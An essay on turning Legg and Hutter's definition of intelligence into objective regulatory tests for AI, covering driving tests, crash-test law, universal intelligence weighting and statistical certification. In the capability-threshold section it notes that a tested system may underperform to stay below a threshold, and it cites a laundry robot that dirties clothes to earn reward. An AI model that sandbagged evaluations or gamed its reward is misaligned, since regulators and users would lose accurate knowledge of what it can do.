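# Measuring an Agent's Ability in Defined Environments as a Basis for Objective Regulatory Standards

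## The proposal and what a regulator would have to fix

Regulators often decide what people may do or sell by measuring performance. A learner must pass a road test before driving alone, and a car maker must show that its cars protect their occupants in a crash. In September 2015 Gary Lea, then a visiting researcher in AI regulation at the Australian National University, suggested how a regulator might set objective standards for artificial intelligence too. His article appeared in The Conversation, and the World Economic Forum republished it as *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*.

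### Lea's proposal and its hurdles

Lea started from the problem that a law about AI, whether it deals with honest advertising or autonomous weapons, cannot operate without a usable definition of AI. He thought "intelligence" was harder to define than "artificial" because philosophers tie it to consciousness, thought, free will and mind, and they show no sign of agreeing about any of them. He recalled a 2014 summit where leading philosophers met on a yacht and reached no consensus. One of them, David Chalmers, doubted that consensus would come within the next century.

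Lea avoided this problem by asking what a regulator cares about, which is the products that AI engineers make and the harm those products might do. If so, the regulator can use the engineers' idea of intelligence rather than the philosophers'. He took his definition from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had based it on the features common to some seventy earlier definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, granted that it is difficult to call any one definition objectively correct, so its appeal for Lea had to be practical. A regulator could manage "objective measures of ability (as defined) of an entity in one or more environments", with the environments also "as defined".

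The definition avoids questions of consciousness and free will because it refers only to what an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, answered the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything by saying that understanding matters only so far as it changes measurable performance. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, sees the same practical advantage in judging systems by their outward behaviour. The definition would not help a court decide whether a robot can be guilty of a crime, but it seems enough for safety standards. Lea had safety in mind, having called safety standards and certification "absolutely essential" a month earlier in The Conversation's *Who's to blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong*.

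Lea also worried that the limits of AIXI might make the definition unusable for regulation. AIXI, which was presented with the definition, is an idealized mathematical agent that would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. A real computer can only approximate it, and it has no model of itself. This obstacle looks smaller than he feared, since an examiner does not need a perfect driver to test learners. A bigger obstacle is that nobody can compute the measure either, because it adds up performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition and said it was not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) later wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

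Lea's other worry is harder to dismiss. To test and certify a product, a regulator has to split intelligence into sub-abilities such as movement or communication, which may conflict with a definition meant to capture general ability. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. Under their definition this is a serious weakness, but it would not matter to a regulator of chess computers. A regulator who follows Lea therefore keeps the form of the definition (an agent, a goal, some environments) but gives up its universal range, and somebody has to decide which environments count.

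### Agent, environment, goal and ability

The British driving test illustrates the terms. The agent is the thing being measured, in this case the learner. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent takes actions and receives observations and a reward. The learner's actions include steering, braking and signalling, and the observations include the view of the road through the windscreen and mirrors.

The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the streets, the traffic, the weather and the examiner's directions. It also includes the scoring, because in Legg and Hutter's scheme the reward comes from the environment. A complete description of the environment is therefore also a description of the test. If the examiner starts to penalise hesitation more heavily, the learner faces a different environment, even though the roads are the same.

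The goal is what the agent has to achieve, in this case a drive that endangers nobody and shows consideration for other road users. Ability is how well the agent can achieve that goal across a stated set of environments. A single driving test gives only one result, from one route on one morning, but the resulting licence is valid for years on roads that weren't part of the test.

### Five choices

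Lea's phrase "as defined" leaves a lot for a regulator to define. To apply a standard, the regulator has to decide which entity to test, for which ability, in which environments, under which test conditions and with which pass mark. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the driving test in Great Britain, has decided all five for learners, and its guidance shows how much each decision involves.

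The regulator has to define which entity is being tested. Even a driving test needs rules for this, because the candidate arrives with a car. DVSA's *Car driving test* requires that any device that would let another person work the accelerator be removed or disabled, so that the examiner measures the candidate alone. The examiner also records whether the car is an automatic, because a pass in an automatic does not cover manual cars. The boundary is less clear for AI, because a developer may sell a trained model by itself or wrap it in software that lets it search the web and run code. The same model could fail a test in one form and pass in the other. A certificate therefore has to name the form it covers, and the regulator has to decide whether the certificate remains valid after an update.

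On ability, DVSA looks for "a competent and considerate driver". It tells examiners that they cannot reasonably expect a new driver to show the skill and road sense of an experienced one. Examiners also record how fuel-efficiently the candidate drives, but this does not affect the result. Someone more worried about emissions could defend making it count.

The environments used in Great Britain's driving test changed on 24 November 2025. According to DVSA's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025), examiners now ask for three stops instead of four, and for an emergency stop in one test in seven instead of one in three. They may also let candidates find their own way for the whole drive. These changes make room for routes with faster and riskier roads, "where location allows". DVSA says that it still examines the same skills. It tried the format at 20 test centres and supports the change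 with examiners' comments and its own visits, but not with accident figures. That may well be a sensible basis, but the decision is a judgement about which roads matter. The roads still differ from place to place, and centres in cities may see little change. In Northern Ireland, which has its own test, routes are "as uniform as possible", according to nidirect's *About the practical test for cars*. Severe weather is hardly tested. DVSA's *How we try and keep driving tests going* (2015) explains that examiners cancel tests in bad conditions, for safety and because a candidate who drew a snowy day would be at a disadvantage. Keeping the test fair between candidates therefore leaves a gap in what it covers, because the licence is also valid in snow.

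Test conditions are everything else the tester fixes. The candidate must drive for at least 30 minutes, may be asked to follow a sat nav, and is not marked down for taking a wrong turning. When the examiner asks how to check tyre pressures or fluid levels, the candidate may refer to the car's information display. If DVSA had forbidden that, the test would have measured something slightly different. For an AI system, the conditions include the time, number of attempts and amount of computing allowed. Tools could count as part of either the entity or the conditions. Those that come with the product are best treated as part of the entity, and those the tester adds as part of the conditions.

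Finally, a regulator would have to set the pass mark, the score at which a measurement changes an agent's legal position. A candidate passes the driving test in Great Britain with no more than 15 ordinary driving faults and no serious or dangerous one. Under that rule, 48% of tests ended in failure in June 2026, according to DVSA's *Driving test marking, faults and results*. Nothing about roads requires the limit to be exactly 15. The rule also weights faults, since one serious fault counts for more than 15 ordinary ones. According to Molina, the composite scores that people now compute for AI systems involve similar choices, because whoever builds one has to pick the tasks and weight each of them, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to do either.

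### What "objective" can mean

American vehicle law gives "objective" a fairly exact meaning. The U.S. Code (*§ 30111. Standards*) requires every motor vehicle safety standard to "be stated in objective terms". A federal appeals court interpreted an earlier version of that requirement in 1972, in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (available from Justia). Car makers had challenged Standard 208, which required cars to protect occupants who do nothing to protect themselves, which in practice meant airbags. Compliance depended on crash tests with a dummy.

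The court held that an objective test must be capable of giving identical results when someone exactly duplicates the conditions, must follow a rational procedure, and must rest on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The dummy did not meet this standard because its specification allowed either a stiff or a flexible neck, which changed the forces on the head, and allowed similar variation in the chest. Two laboratories could each build a dummy to the specification, crash the same model of car and disagree about whether the car complied. The agency promised not to penalise a manufacturer if differences between dummies explained a bad result. The court called this illusory because the agency would have to use its own judgement to decide when the promise applied.

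So a regulator can reasonably call a standard objective if its terms are fixed in advance, another tester can repeat the measurement, and nobody exercises discretion when applying it. These conditions concern only how a standard is applied. The same judges deferred to the agency on what to require in the first place. The evidence on airbags and seat belts was mixed. Belts did better when a car rolled over or was hit more than once. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a combined lap and shoulder belt had died at under 60 miles per hour. But only about 1 to 5% of Americans used that combination, and an airbag works even for people who forget their belts. Which device does better in a test depends partly on whether the dummy wears a belt. That is a choice of environment, which the court left to the agency. A better dummy would have made the test repeatable, but someone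 would still have had to decide whether to test the car with unbelted occupants.

By the court's criteria, most of the British driving test is not objective. The eyesight check comes close, because the candidate has to read a number plate with characters 79 millimetres high from 20 metres away. Elsewhere the examiner decides. DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking* defines a serious fault as one that is potentially dangerous or breaks the law. In its junction example, a candidate who looks but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, making it slow down, commits an ordinary fault if safety was not compromised, while one who pulls out without looking properly commits a serious fault and fails. DVSA trains and supervises its examiners to mark to a uniform standard, which narrows their discretion but does not remove it.

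Driving test results are not always repeatable. In late 1998, researchers at Britain's Transport Research Laboratory had candidates at 20 centres take the test twice, as Baughan and Simpson describe in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*. The two results differed for "a substantial proportion" of candidates, according to Baughan and Sexton in *Driving Tests*, who argue that inconsistent driving by the candidates probably explains much of the difference. Tighter marking rules help when two examiners disagree about the same drive, but not when a candidate drives well one day and badly another. An AI system whose output varies from run to run presents the same difficulty.

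Removing discretion altogether also has a drawback. An instrument can record the distance to the kerb much more easily than whether the driver has understood what a cyclist is about to do. A regulator who insists on instrument readings may therefore measure distance very repeatably and miss the driver's understanding, which matters more.

### Minimum standards and capability thresholds

The driving test is a minimum standard, a rule that sets how able a person must be before driving, or an agent before being used. The U.S. Code likewise defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard" for performance. A minimum standard can still be demanding. General Motors disputed this in the 1970s, and Berndt (1977), writing to the company as acting chief counsel of the US vehicle regulator, discussed the agency's position that minimum standards are not the same as "minimal" ones. The court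 in the Chrysler case had already accepted that a standard may require performance that manufacturers can reach only by developing their technology further.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra duties or restrictions begin, because the ability itself is dangerous. For example, a regulator might require stronger security around any AI system that can break into company networks without help, or restrict who may use it. This is the reverse of a minimum standard, under which a system needs a high score to be permitted.

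This reverses the tested party's incentives. A driving candidate wants to pass, so the examiner has no reason to wonder whether they stalled on purpose. The examiner worries instead that someone will pass through luck or by learning the routes; DVSA declines to support apps that offer test routes and urges learners to practise on all types of road. Under a capability threshold, the developer gains from a low score, so the tester has to ask whether the system failed because it lacked the ability or because nobody tried hard enough to bring it out. A success is much more informative, because a system that breaks into the test network can do so under those conditions, whatever its other results.

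This also affects the choice of test conditions. For a minimum standard, it makes sense to test under ordinary conditions of use, because that is where people will rely on the product. For a capability threshold, the tester has reason to allow plenty of time, tools and repeated attempts, because a determined misuser would use them. Some products could face both kinds of rule for much the same ability. A system sold to find security flaws has to find enough of them to be worth relying on, but it may cross a threshold if it finds and exploits them too well. Its developer would then have reason to aim for a score between the minimum and the threshold.

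## Scoring an agent over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter also turned the definition Lea quoted into a formula. It appeals to a regulator because if an agent's score covered every possible environment, no manufacturer could complain that the tester had picked the wrong ones. But infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so somebody has to weight them, and choosing the weights is much like choosing the environments.

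### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter begin with one agent in one environment, where the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time. A better agent would also keep count of the results, in case the coins are biased. The value V is the total reward an agent can expect to collect in an environment.

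Scoring an agent by its total reward requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid a separate setting for patience, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The rules of each environment then determine how much early success counts, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

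They include every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an environment can still be random, because a program can state the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. To combine the scores, Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its simplicity. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the weight is 2^(−K). An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum:

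universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Each extra bit of description halves the weight, since a bit has two possible values. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong. For agents that apply Occam's razor to do well on average, as Legg and Hutter wanted, simple environments must count for more than complex ones.

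Giving simpler environments more weight is an odd way to set a safety standard, though it makes sense in a theory of learning. A simple environment may be hard, and it may not matter to anyone. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is trivially easy because it gives full reward whatever the agent does. They also estimate that Deep Blue would rank below a basic learning program that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so brilliance at chess adds little to the total. A city street at rush hour would take a far longer program, so an agent's performance there would barely affect its score.

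### The same agents in another language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Strictly, K depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs, but it helps to picture this as a programming language. A toy example with three simulated roads shows the effect this can have, using unrealistically short description lengths to keep the arithmetic easy.

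| Road | K in language 1 | Weight | K in language 2 | Weight | V for agent A | V for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wet | 3 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Snow | 5 | 0.03125 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In language 1, agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006, or about 0.256. Agent B scores 0.100 + 0.113 + 0.028, or about 0.241, so A is more intelligent. Now suppose that in language 2 roads are wet by default, so a programmer has to add an instruction to make them dry. The roads and both agents' driving are unchanged, but B now leads by about 0.303 to 0.169.

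Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, but argued that changing the language can change K only by a limited amount, because a program in one language will run in another with a translator added in front. The translator has a fixed length, however complicated the environment is. In the toy case, no description changed by more than one bit, so no weight changed by more than a factor of two, yet the ranking still reversed. A translator of 100 bits, which is a very short program, could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter accepted that the order of two agents can depend on the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple.

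In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved that AIXI, the ideal agent with the top score on one reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Their proof uses an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets the highest reward forever or none at all. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. AIXI therefore scores near the minimum if its preferred first action is the one that brings no reward. Leike and Hutter, who called the measure "entirely subjective", also proved that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives a score as close to the maximum as one likes.

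Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and one could fairly object that nobody would choose one. But excluding them requires a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for the machines that other machines can imitate most easily and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some agreed machine, but as Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out, this "just pushes the choice" back to the agreed machine. Requiring a short translator is also weak protection in at least one direction. One of the bad machines needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, yet it can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary routine for as long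 as the routine's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

The result means that mathematics alone does not determine which reference machine to use, though some machines may still give sensible rankings. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had listed "objective" among the measure's properties, and they were right in the sense that no opinion enters into the score once everyone has agreed on a machine. The court in the Chrysler case required much the same of crash tests.

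### Approximations that a computer can run

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly in any language, because no program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. A tester could run them all and check their output, but some may never finish, and no general procedure can determine which ones will (the halting problem). A tester who finds a short description knows that K is no larger than its length, but usually cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

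Legg and Veness avoided calculating K by drawing programs at random, bit by bit. A particular ten-bit program turns up once in 1,024 draws on average, and a particular eleven-bit program half as often. Shorter programs therefore appear more often, in the right proportion, and the tester only has to average the agent's scores. They wrote their environments in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added a ninth for randomness. They dealt with the halting problem by discarding any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.

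Legg and Veness tried the test on six agents, mostly with 10,000 sampled programs each. When the agents had 100,000 steps in each environment, they ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest. With fewer steps, MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because it learns slowly. So even with the language fixed, the ranking depended on how many steps the tester allowed.

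The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols available or swapped the order in which the program wrote rewards and observations, which is better news for the measure than the 2015 proofs might suggest. But these were small changes to BF, the only language they had tried. They expected switching to a different language to affect the results for agents of limited ability. A language built around lists, such as Lisp, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, so a developer who wanted a higher score would do best to work on those. If a regulator adopted such a test, its choice of language would affect what companies build.

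*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed another design, an "anytime" test, meaning that the tester can stop whenever time runs out and still have an estimate. According to *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011), the test uses a finite sample of environments and a computable substitute for K, and adjusts the environments' complexity towards a level that suits the agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also argued for restricting the environments so that an agent acting at random earns zero on average and no action traps an agent in permanent success or failure.

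The ban on traps excludes the environment that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. It also makes scores easier to compare, since one unlucky move cannot spoil a whole session. However, it also excludes fatal accidents. Regulators of cars or surgical robots care a great deal about irreversible mistakes, so the ban could make a safety test much worse even if it improves a test of learning.

### Twenty people and a learning program

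Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including both designers of the anytime test, built a simplified version without the adaptive part. They gave it to 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department, and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

Each test had seven environments, each made up of three to nine coloured squares. At every step the player moved to a connected square or stayed put. Two other figures, which the researchers called Good and Evil, moved around the same squares in fixed, repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards. The researchers didn't tell players which figure was which, and used symbols that gave no hint. Players had 20 steps in the smallest environment, 80 in the largest, and 350 across all seven. The researchers generated 20 such tests, each taken by one person and by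 Q-learning.

Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random could expect zero. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.506). Both kinds of player tended to earn less when the patterns of Good and Evil were more complex (the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for Q-learning), so the test was not just producing noise.

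Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they took the result as a sign that their test was not general enough. They mainly suspected the weighting, because a preference for simple environments produces many simple patterns and leaves hardly any room for social skill or for knowledge that builds up over time. Legg and Veness suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also thought that the test differed greatly from the universal measure, because its environments did not come from a full programming language.

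The comparison also calls for caution because the researchers had chosen Q-learning's two main settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same general kind, whereas the people had only the instructions. Twenty people is a small group, and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises a further problem with any contest of this type, which is that a program pursues only the score, while a person may care more about enjoying the game.

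The test may also have been roughly right. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses. People may not perform very well on average across all computable environments. The experiment cannot settle this, because nobody knows the true universal score of a person or of Q-learning.

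Under either explanation, the result supports a claim only about the environments in the test. On small grids with repeating patterns, over 350 steps, Q-learning collects about as much reward as university staff do. That gives a regulator no reason to let Q-learning do anything else that university staff do. The researchers could see this because they already knew a lot about both Q-learning and people. A regulator testing a new kind of agent would not have that knowledge, and might conclude from a similar score that the agent is as capable as a person. A year later, the same group (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) wrote in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that some of the formal approaches had not produced tests that work for every kind of subject.

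### Objections to the definition itself

Some critics object to this type of definition whichever reference machine is chosen. Chen argues that it is too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, and some viruses infect several species, yet few people would call either intelligent. He also thinks such definitions undervalue planning, because they judge an agent by how it copes with its current environment. These objections count against the definition as an account of intelligence but matter less for regulation, since a regulator who wants to know whether a machine can cope with ice does not need to decide whether that ability is intelligence.

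Chen's objection about testing is more serious for a regulator. Nobody can list every environment and task, so any test will miss some, and its results will be biased relative to the real world. He proposes instead to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. That may be a better definition, but it has the same problem, because a tester would still have to choose which predictions to ask for.

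Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's scheme assumes a clear boundary between agent and environment and a goal that is already fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas think general intelligence begins earlier, in working out what the problem is. Legg and Hutter (2006) had partly conceded the point about goals in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. A universe has no notion of reward for a particular agent, they wrote, so reward is always somebody's interpretation of what has happened.

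A regulator can accept all of this because it has to specify the entity and the goal anyway, but it has to specify the goal well. Chen imagines a laundry robot that earns reward by cleaning dirty clothes, so it dirties clean clothes to wash them again. The robot would have an excellent V, and whoever wrote the scoring rule would be at fault.

Weinbaum and Veitas make another objection that does apply to regulation: an environment may contain other intelligent agents, whose goals and behaviour develop as they interact with the agent being tested. A driverless car might pass a test among pedestrians who have never met one. A year later, pedestrians may have learned that the car always stops, and may step out in front of it far more often. The car's success would then have made the regulator's description of the environment out of date, even though it was accurate on the day of the test.

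### Choosing the weights openly

Most of these difficulties shrink if the regulator gives up on a universal score and publishes a list of environments with a weight for each. The agent's score is then the weighted sum of its V in each environment. This calculation doesn't use K, which nobody can compute, and doesn't require a choice of reference machine. How many tests it takes to estimate each V is a separate problem. Chen's complaint that the list will leave things out remains true, but people can read the list and say what is missing.

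A regulator loses little by not scoring an agent over every possible environment. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universal agent such as AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but that doesn't matter to its passengers.

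Legg and Veness made a similar suggestion, that if a tester does use a complicated reference machine, it should resemble the real world, so that each challenge appears in the test about as often as it does in life. A regulator could approximate this much more directly by weighting each type of road by the share of driving done on it.

That is a reasonable way to set weights, but other ways can give different answers. In the toy case, agent A beats agent B only if the dry road has more than about 58% of the total weight. Its weight was 62% under language 1 and 31% under language 2, for reasons unrelated to driving. Suppose instead that 80% of driving but only 40% of road deaths happen on dry roads. A wins by 0.76 to 0.50 if the regulator weights roads by the amount of driving, but B wins by 0.70 to 0.48 if the regulator weights them by deaths.

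Better measurement would not settle which of these weightings to use, because the values of V are the same in both. The regulator can learn from statistics how often roads are wet and how many people die on them, but it must decide as a matter of policy whether to weight by miles or by deaths, and how much extra to allow for people who live where it snows and have to drive anyway. Until it decides, the makers of A and B will each recommend their own weights, and both could defend their choice honestly.

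## What a finite number of tests can certify

After a regulator publishes its list of environments and weights, it must still estimate how well an agent does in each environment from a limited number of tests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when such tests can support a claim about untested cases. The answer depends largely on whether the claim is about average performance or the absence of failures.

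Wu and colleagues define a task as a source of test questions together with a judge that marks the answers. In arithmetic, one task might be the sum 17 + 25. The task family contains every task the claim covers, such as all possible additions. A capability, their word for an ability, is any summary of how the agent performs across the whole family, such as a list of the failure rates for each task or just the highest rate. An evaluation protocol is a rule for choosing a finite number of questions and using the marked answers to estimate the capability. The tester may choose each question based on earlier answers but may not look inside the agent.

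A protocol has to work for every agent it might be used to test. The tester chooses a tolerable error, ε, and a tolerable probability, δ, that the estimate is off by more than ε. If both are 0.05, the estimate must fall within five percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

### A handful of runs

Some tests are so expensive that testers run them only a few times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A system with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is above about 78%, but not that it is above 90%.

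Mixed results leave the true success rate even more uncertain. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on another AISI network, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. An earlier version of the model succeeded half as often, in 3 of 10 runs, but a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally able (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples).

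The usual formula for error bars fails here because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results. If an agent succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, the error bar has zero width, as if the tester were certain of the success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

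The range of 26% to 88% comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is more cautious and tends to give wider intervals than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for 6 in 10 runs from about 31% to 83%. If a regulator restricts any system whose success rate is above 30% with this degree of confidence, the same ten runs would trigger the restriction under Wilson but not under Clopper–Pearson. The regulator therefore has to name the method in advance for the standard to be objective.

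These intervals assume that the runs are independent, and they apply only to repeats of the same test. A thousand more runs on the same network would narrow the interval for that network but would not show the success rate on any other.

### Average performance in several environments

Suppose a regulator wants to know an agent's failure rate in 20 environments, each to within five percentage points, and wants to be 95% confident that all 20 estimates are that close. The simplest protocol is to test each environment separately. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, will mislead:

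chance of missing by more than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

To keep the total chance of a miss at 5%, the regulator can allow each of the 20 environments a twentieth of that, or 0.25%. With ε at 0.05, this takes about 1,337 tests in each environment and some 26,700 in all. A single environment tested alone would need only 738, because only one estimate could go wrong. Increasing precision requires more additional tests than increasing confidence does. Halving ε to 0.025 would quadruple the total to about 107,000.

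If the environments are unrelated, a cleverer protocol can't reduce the number of tests much. Wu and colleagues proved that with m such environments the number must grow at least in proportion to m/ε². Their proof imagines an agent whose failure rate in each environment is either a little above or a little below one half (60% or 40% when ε is 0.05), with a separate coin toss deciding which. Results from one environment then give no information about any other, and telling 60% from 40% takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε² in each. The bound also applies to a regulator who only wants the failure rate in the worst environment, because the regulator doesn't know beforehand which one is worst.

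The regulator needs far fewer tests if it only checks whether the agent's failure rate is below a limit, such as 5%, in every environment. An agent that fails 5% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. If the regulator requires 59 clean tests in each of the 20 environments, or 1,180 in all, an agent with a failure rate of 5% or more in any of them has less than a 5% chance of passing.

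But such a rule also rejects good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tests, fifty times better than the standard requires, would pass just 31% of the time. Allowing a few failures would be fairer to such an agent but would take more tests. Stricter limits also require more tests. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million tests would take about 3 million tests without a failure, which is why proving a car safe on the road takes so many miles.

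### Sharing test cases between environments

Environments often overlap, so one test can serve several of them. Wu and colleagues treat an environment as a mix of test cases, such as the mix of junctions that drivers meet in one town. If one town's junctions are 80% dry and 20% wet, and another's are 20% dry and 80% wet, a tester could build one pool of cases, half dry and half wet, and use it for both. To estimate the failure rate in the first town, the tester counts each dry result 1.6 times (0.8 divided by 0.5) and each wet result 0.4 times. For the second town, the tester swaps the weights.

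Reweighting makes an estimate noisier because some results count for much more than others. The average of the squared weights measures how much noisier. Here it is half of 1.6² plus half of 0.4², or 1.36. Subtracting 1 gives 0.36, the χ² divergence between the town and the pool. The χ²-radius, V, is the largest divergence between any environment and the pool, when the tester has chosen the pool to make that largest divergence as small as possible. Wu and colleagues showed that the number of tests needs to grow only in proportion to (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε². Apart from the logarithm, testing for both towns takes about 1.36 times as many tests as testing for one, instead of twice as many.

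If the environments are nearly identical, all the weights are close to 1, V is close to zero, and testing for all of them takes only slightly more tests than testing for one. The logarithm remains, and Wu and colleagues proved that it cannot be removed in general, because many estimates must all be right at once. If the environments have no cases in common, the best pool gives each an equal share. For any one environment, only one result in m is relevant, and it gets a weight of m. The average squared weight is also m, so the tester must in effect test every environment separately.

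Sharing can even cover infinitely many environments, if each closely resembles one on a finite list. In an example from the paper, every test case consists of k yes/no features, and the environments differ only in how likely each feature is to be a yes. The features could be whether each of k junctions on a journey is wet, and the environments could be every climate from always dry to always wet. The number of tests needed then grows roughly with the square root of k.

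These savings depend on the pool containing enough of the types of case that matter in each environment. If a type of case is common in one town but very rare in the pool, a few results get enormous weights and the estimate for that town becomes unreliable. Wu and colleagues' proof that V is the right measure of cost also assumes there are no such extreme mismatches, and they leave open whether it holds without that assumption.

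### Failures hidden among many inputs

An agent with an excellent average score may still fail in particular cases. For arithmetic or obeying a safety rule, a regulator may want to know that the agent never fails, or fails on at most a few inputs. Black-box testing cannot in general establish this.

If an input consists of n yes/no features, there are 2^n possible inputs. With 40 features, that is about 1.1 trillion. Suppose that one agent is perfect and another fails on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs, at a position chosen at random. Each test has less than one chance in a billion of landing in the block, and the chance that any of 270 million tests does so is still below 25%. If none does, the tester has seen only correct answers and cannot tell which agent it has. Choosing questions adaptively doesn't help, because correct answers don't indicate where to look next. Any protocol that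 stops at 270 million tests will therefore, for at least one agent, have more than a one-in-three chance of miscounting the failures by more than 500. Wu and colleagues' theorem generalises this argument.

Certifying only simple systems does not avoid the problem, because the faulty agent is simple. It needs only one extra rule, which makes it fail when the input lies between two fixed numbers, and a very small circuit can implement that rule. The theorem holds even when the tester asks more questions than there are bits in the agent's program.

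For many products these hidden failures would not matter. The faulty agent fails on about one input in a billion, which is far better than most standards require, and its users will hardly ever notice if inputs arrive more or less at random. But an attacker who discovers the block can exploit it every time, and the average over random inputs is then a poor measure of the harm. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the agent will face attackers before choosing between the two kinds of claim.

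### What extra assumptions buy

Testers can do better if they know something that links the cases they tried to the ones they did not. In a favourable example from Wu and colleagues, the tester knows that the agent computes a parity function, meaning that it looks at a fixed set of the yes/no features and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. An agent that looks at the wrong set will be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time.

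In *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, Chojecki (2025) instead assumes that an agent's score varies smoothly across a space of all possible sets of tests, changing by at most L points per unit of distance between sets. If every possible set lies within a short distance d of one the tester has tried, the agent's score on any set can be at most 2 × L × d points below its lowest score on the tried sets. For example, if L is 10 points and d is 0.1, an agent that scores at least 70 on every tried set would score at least 68 on any other.

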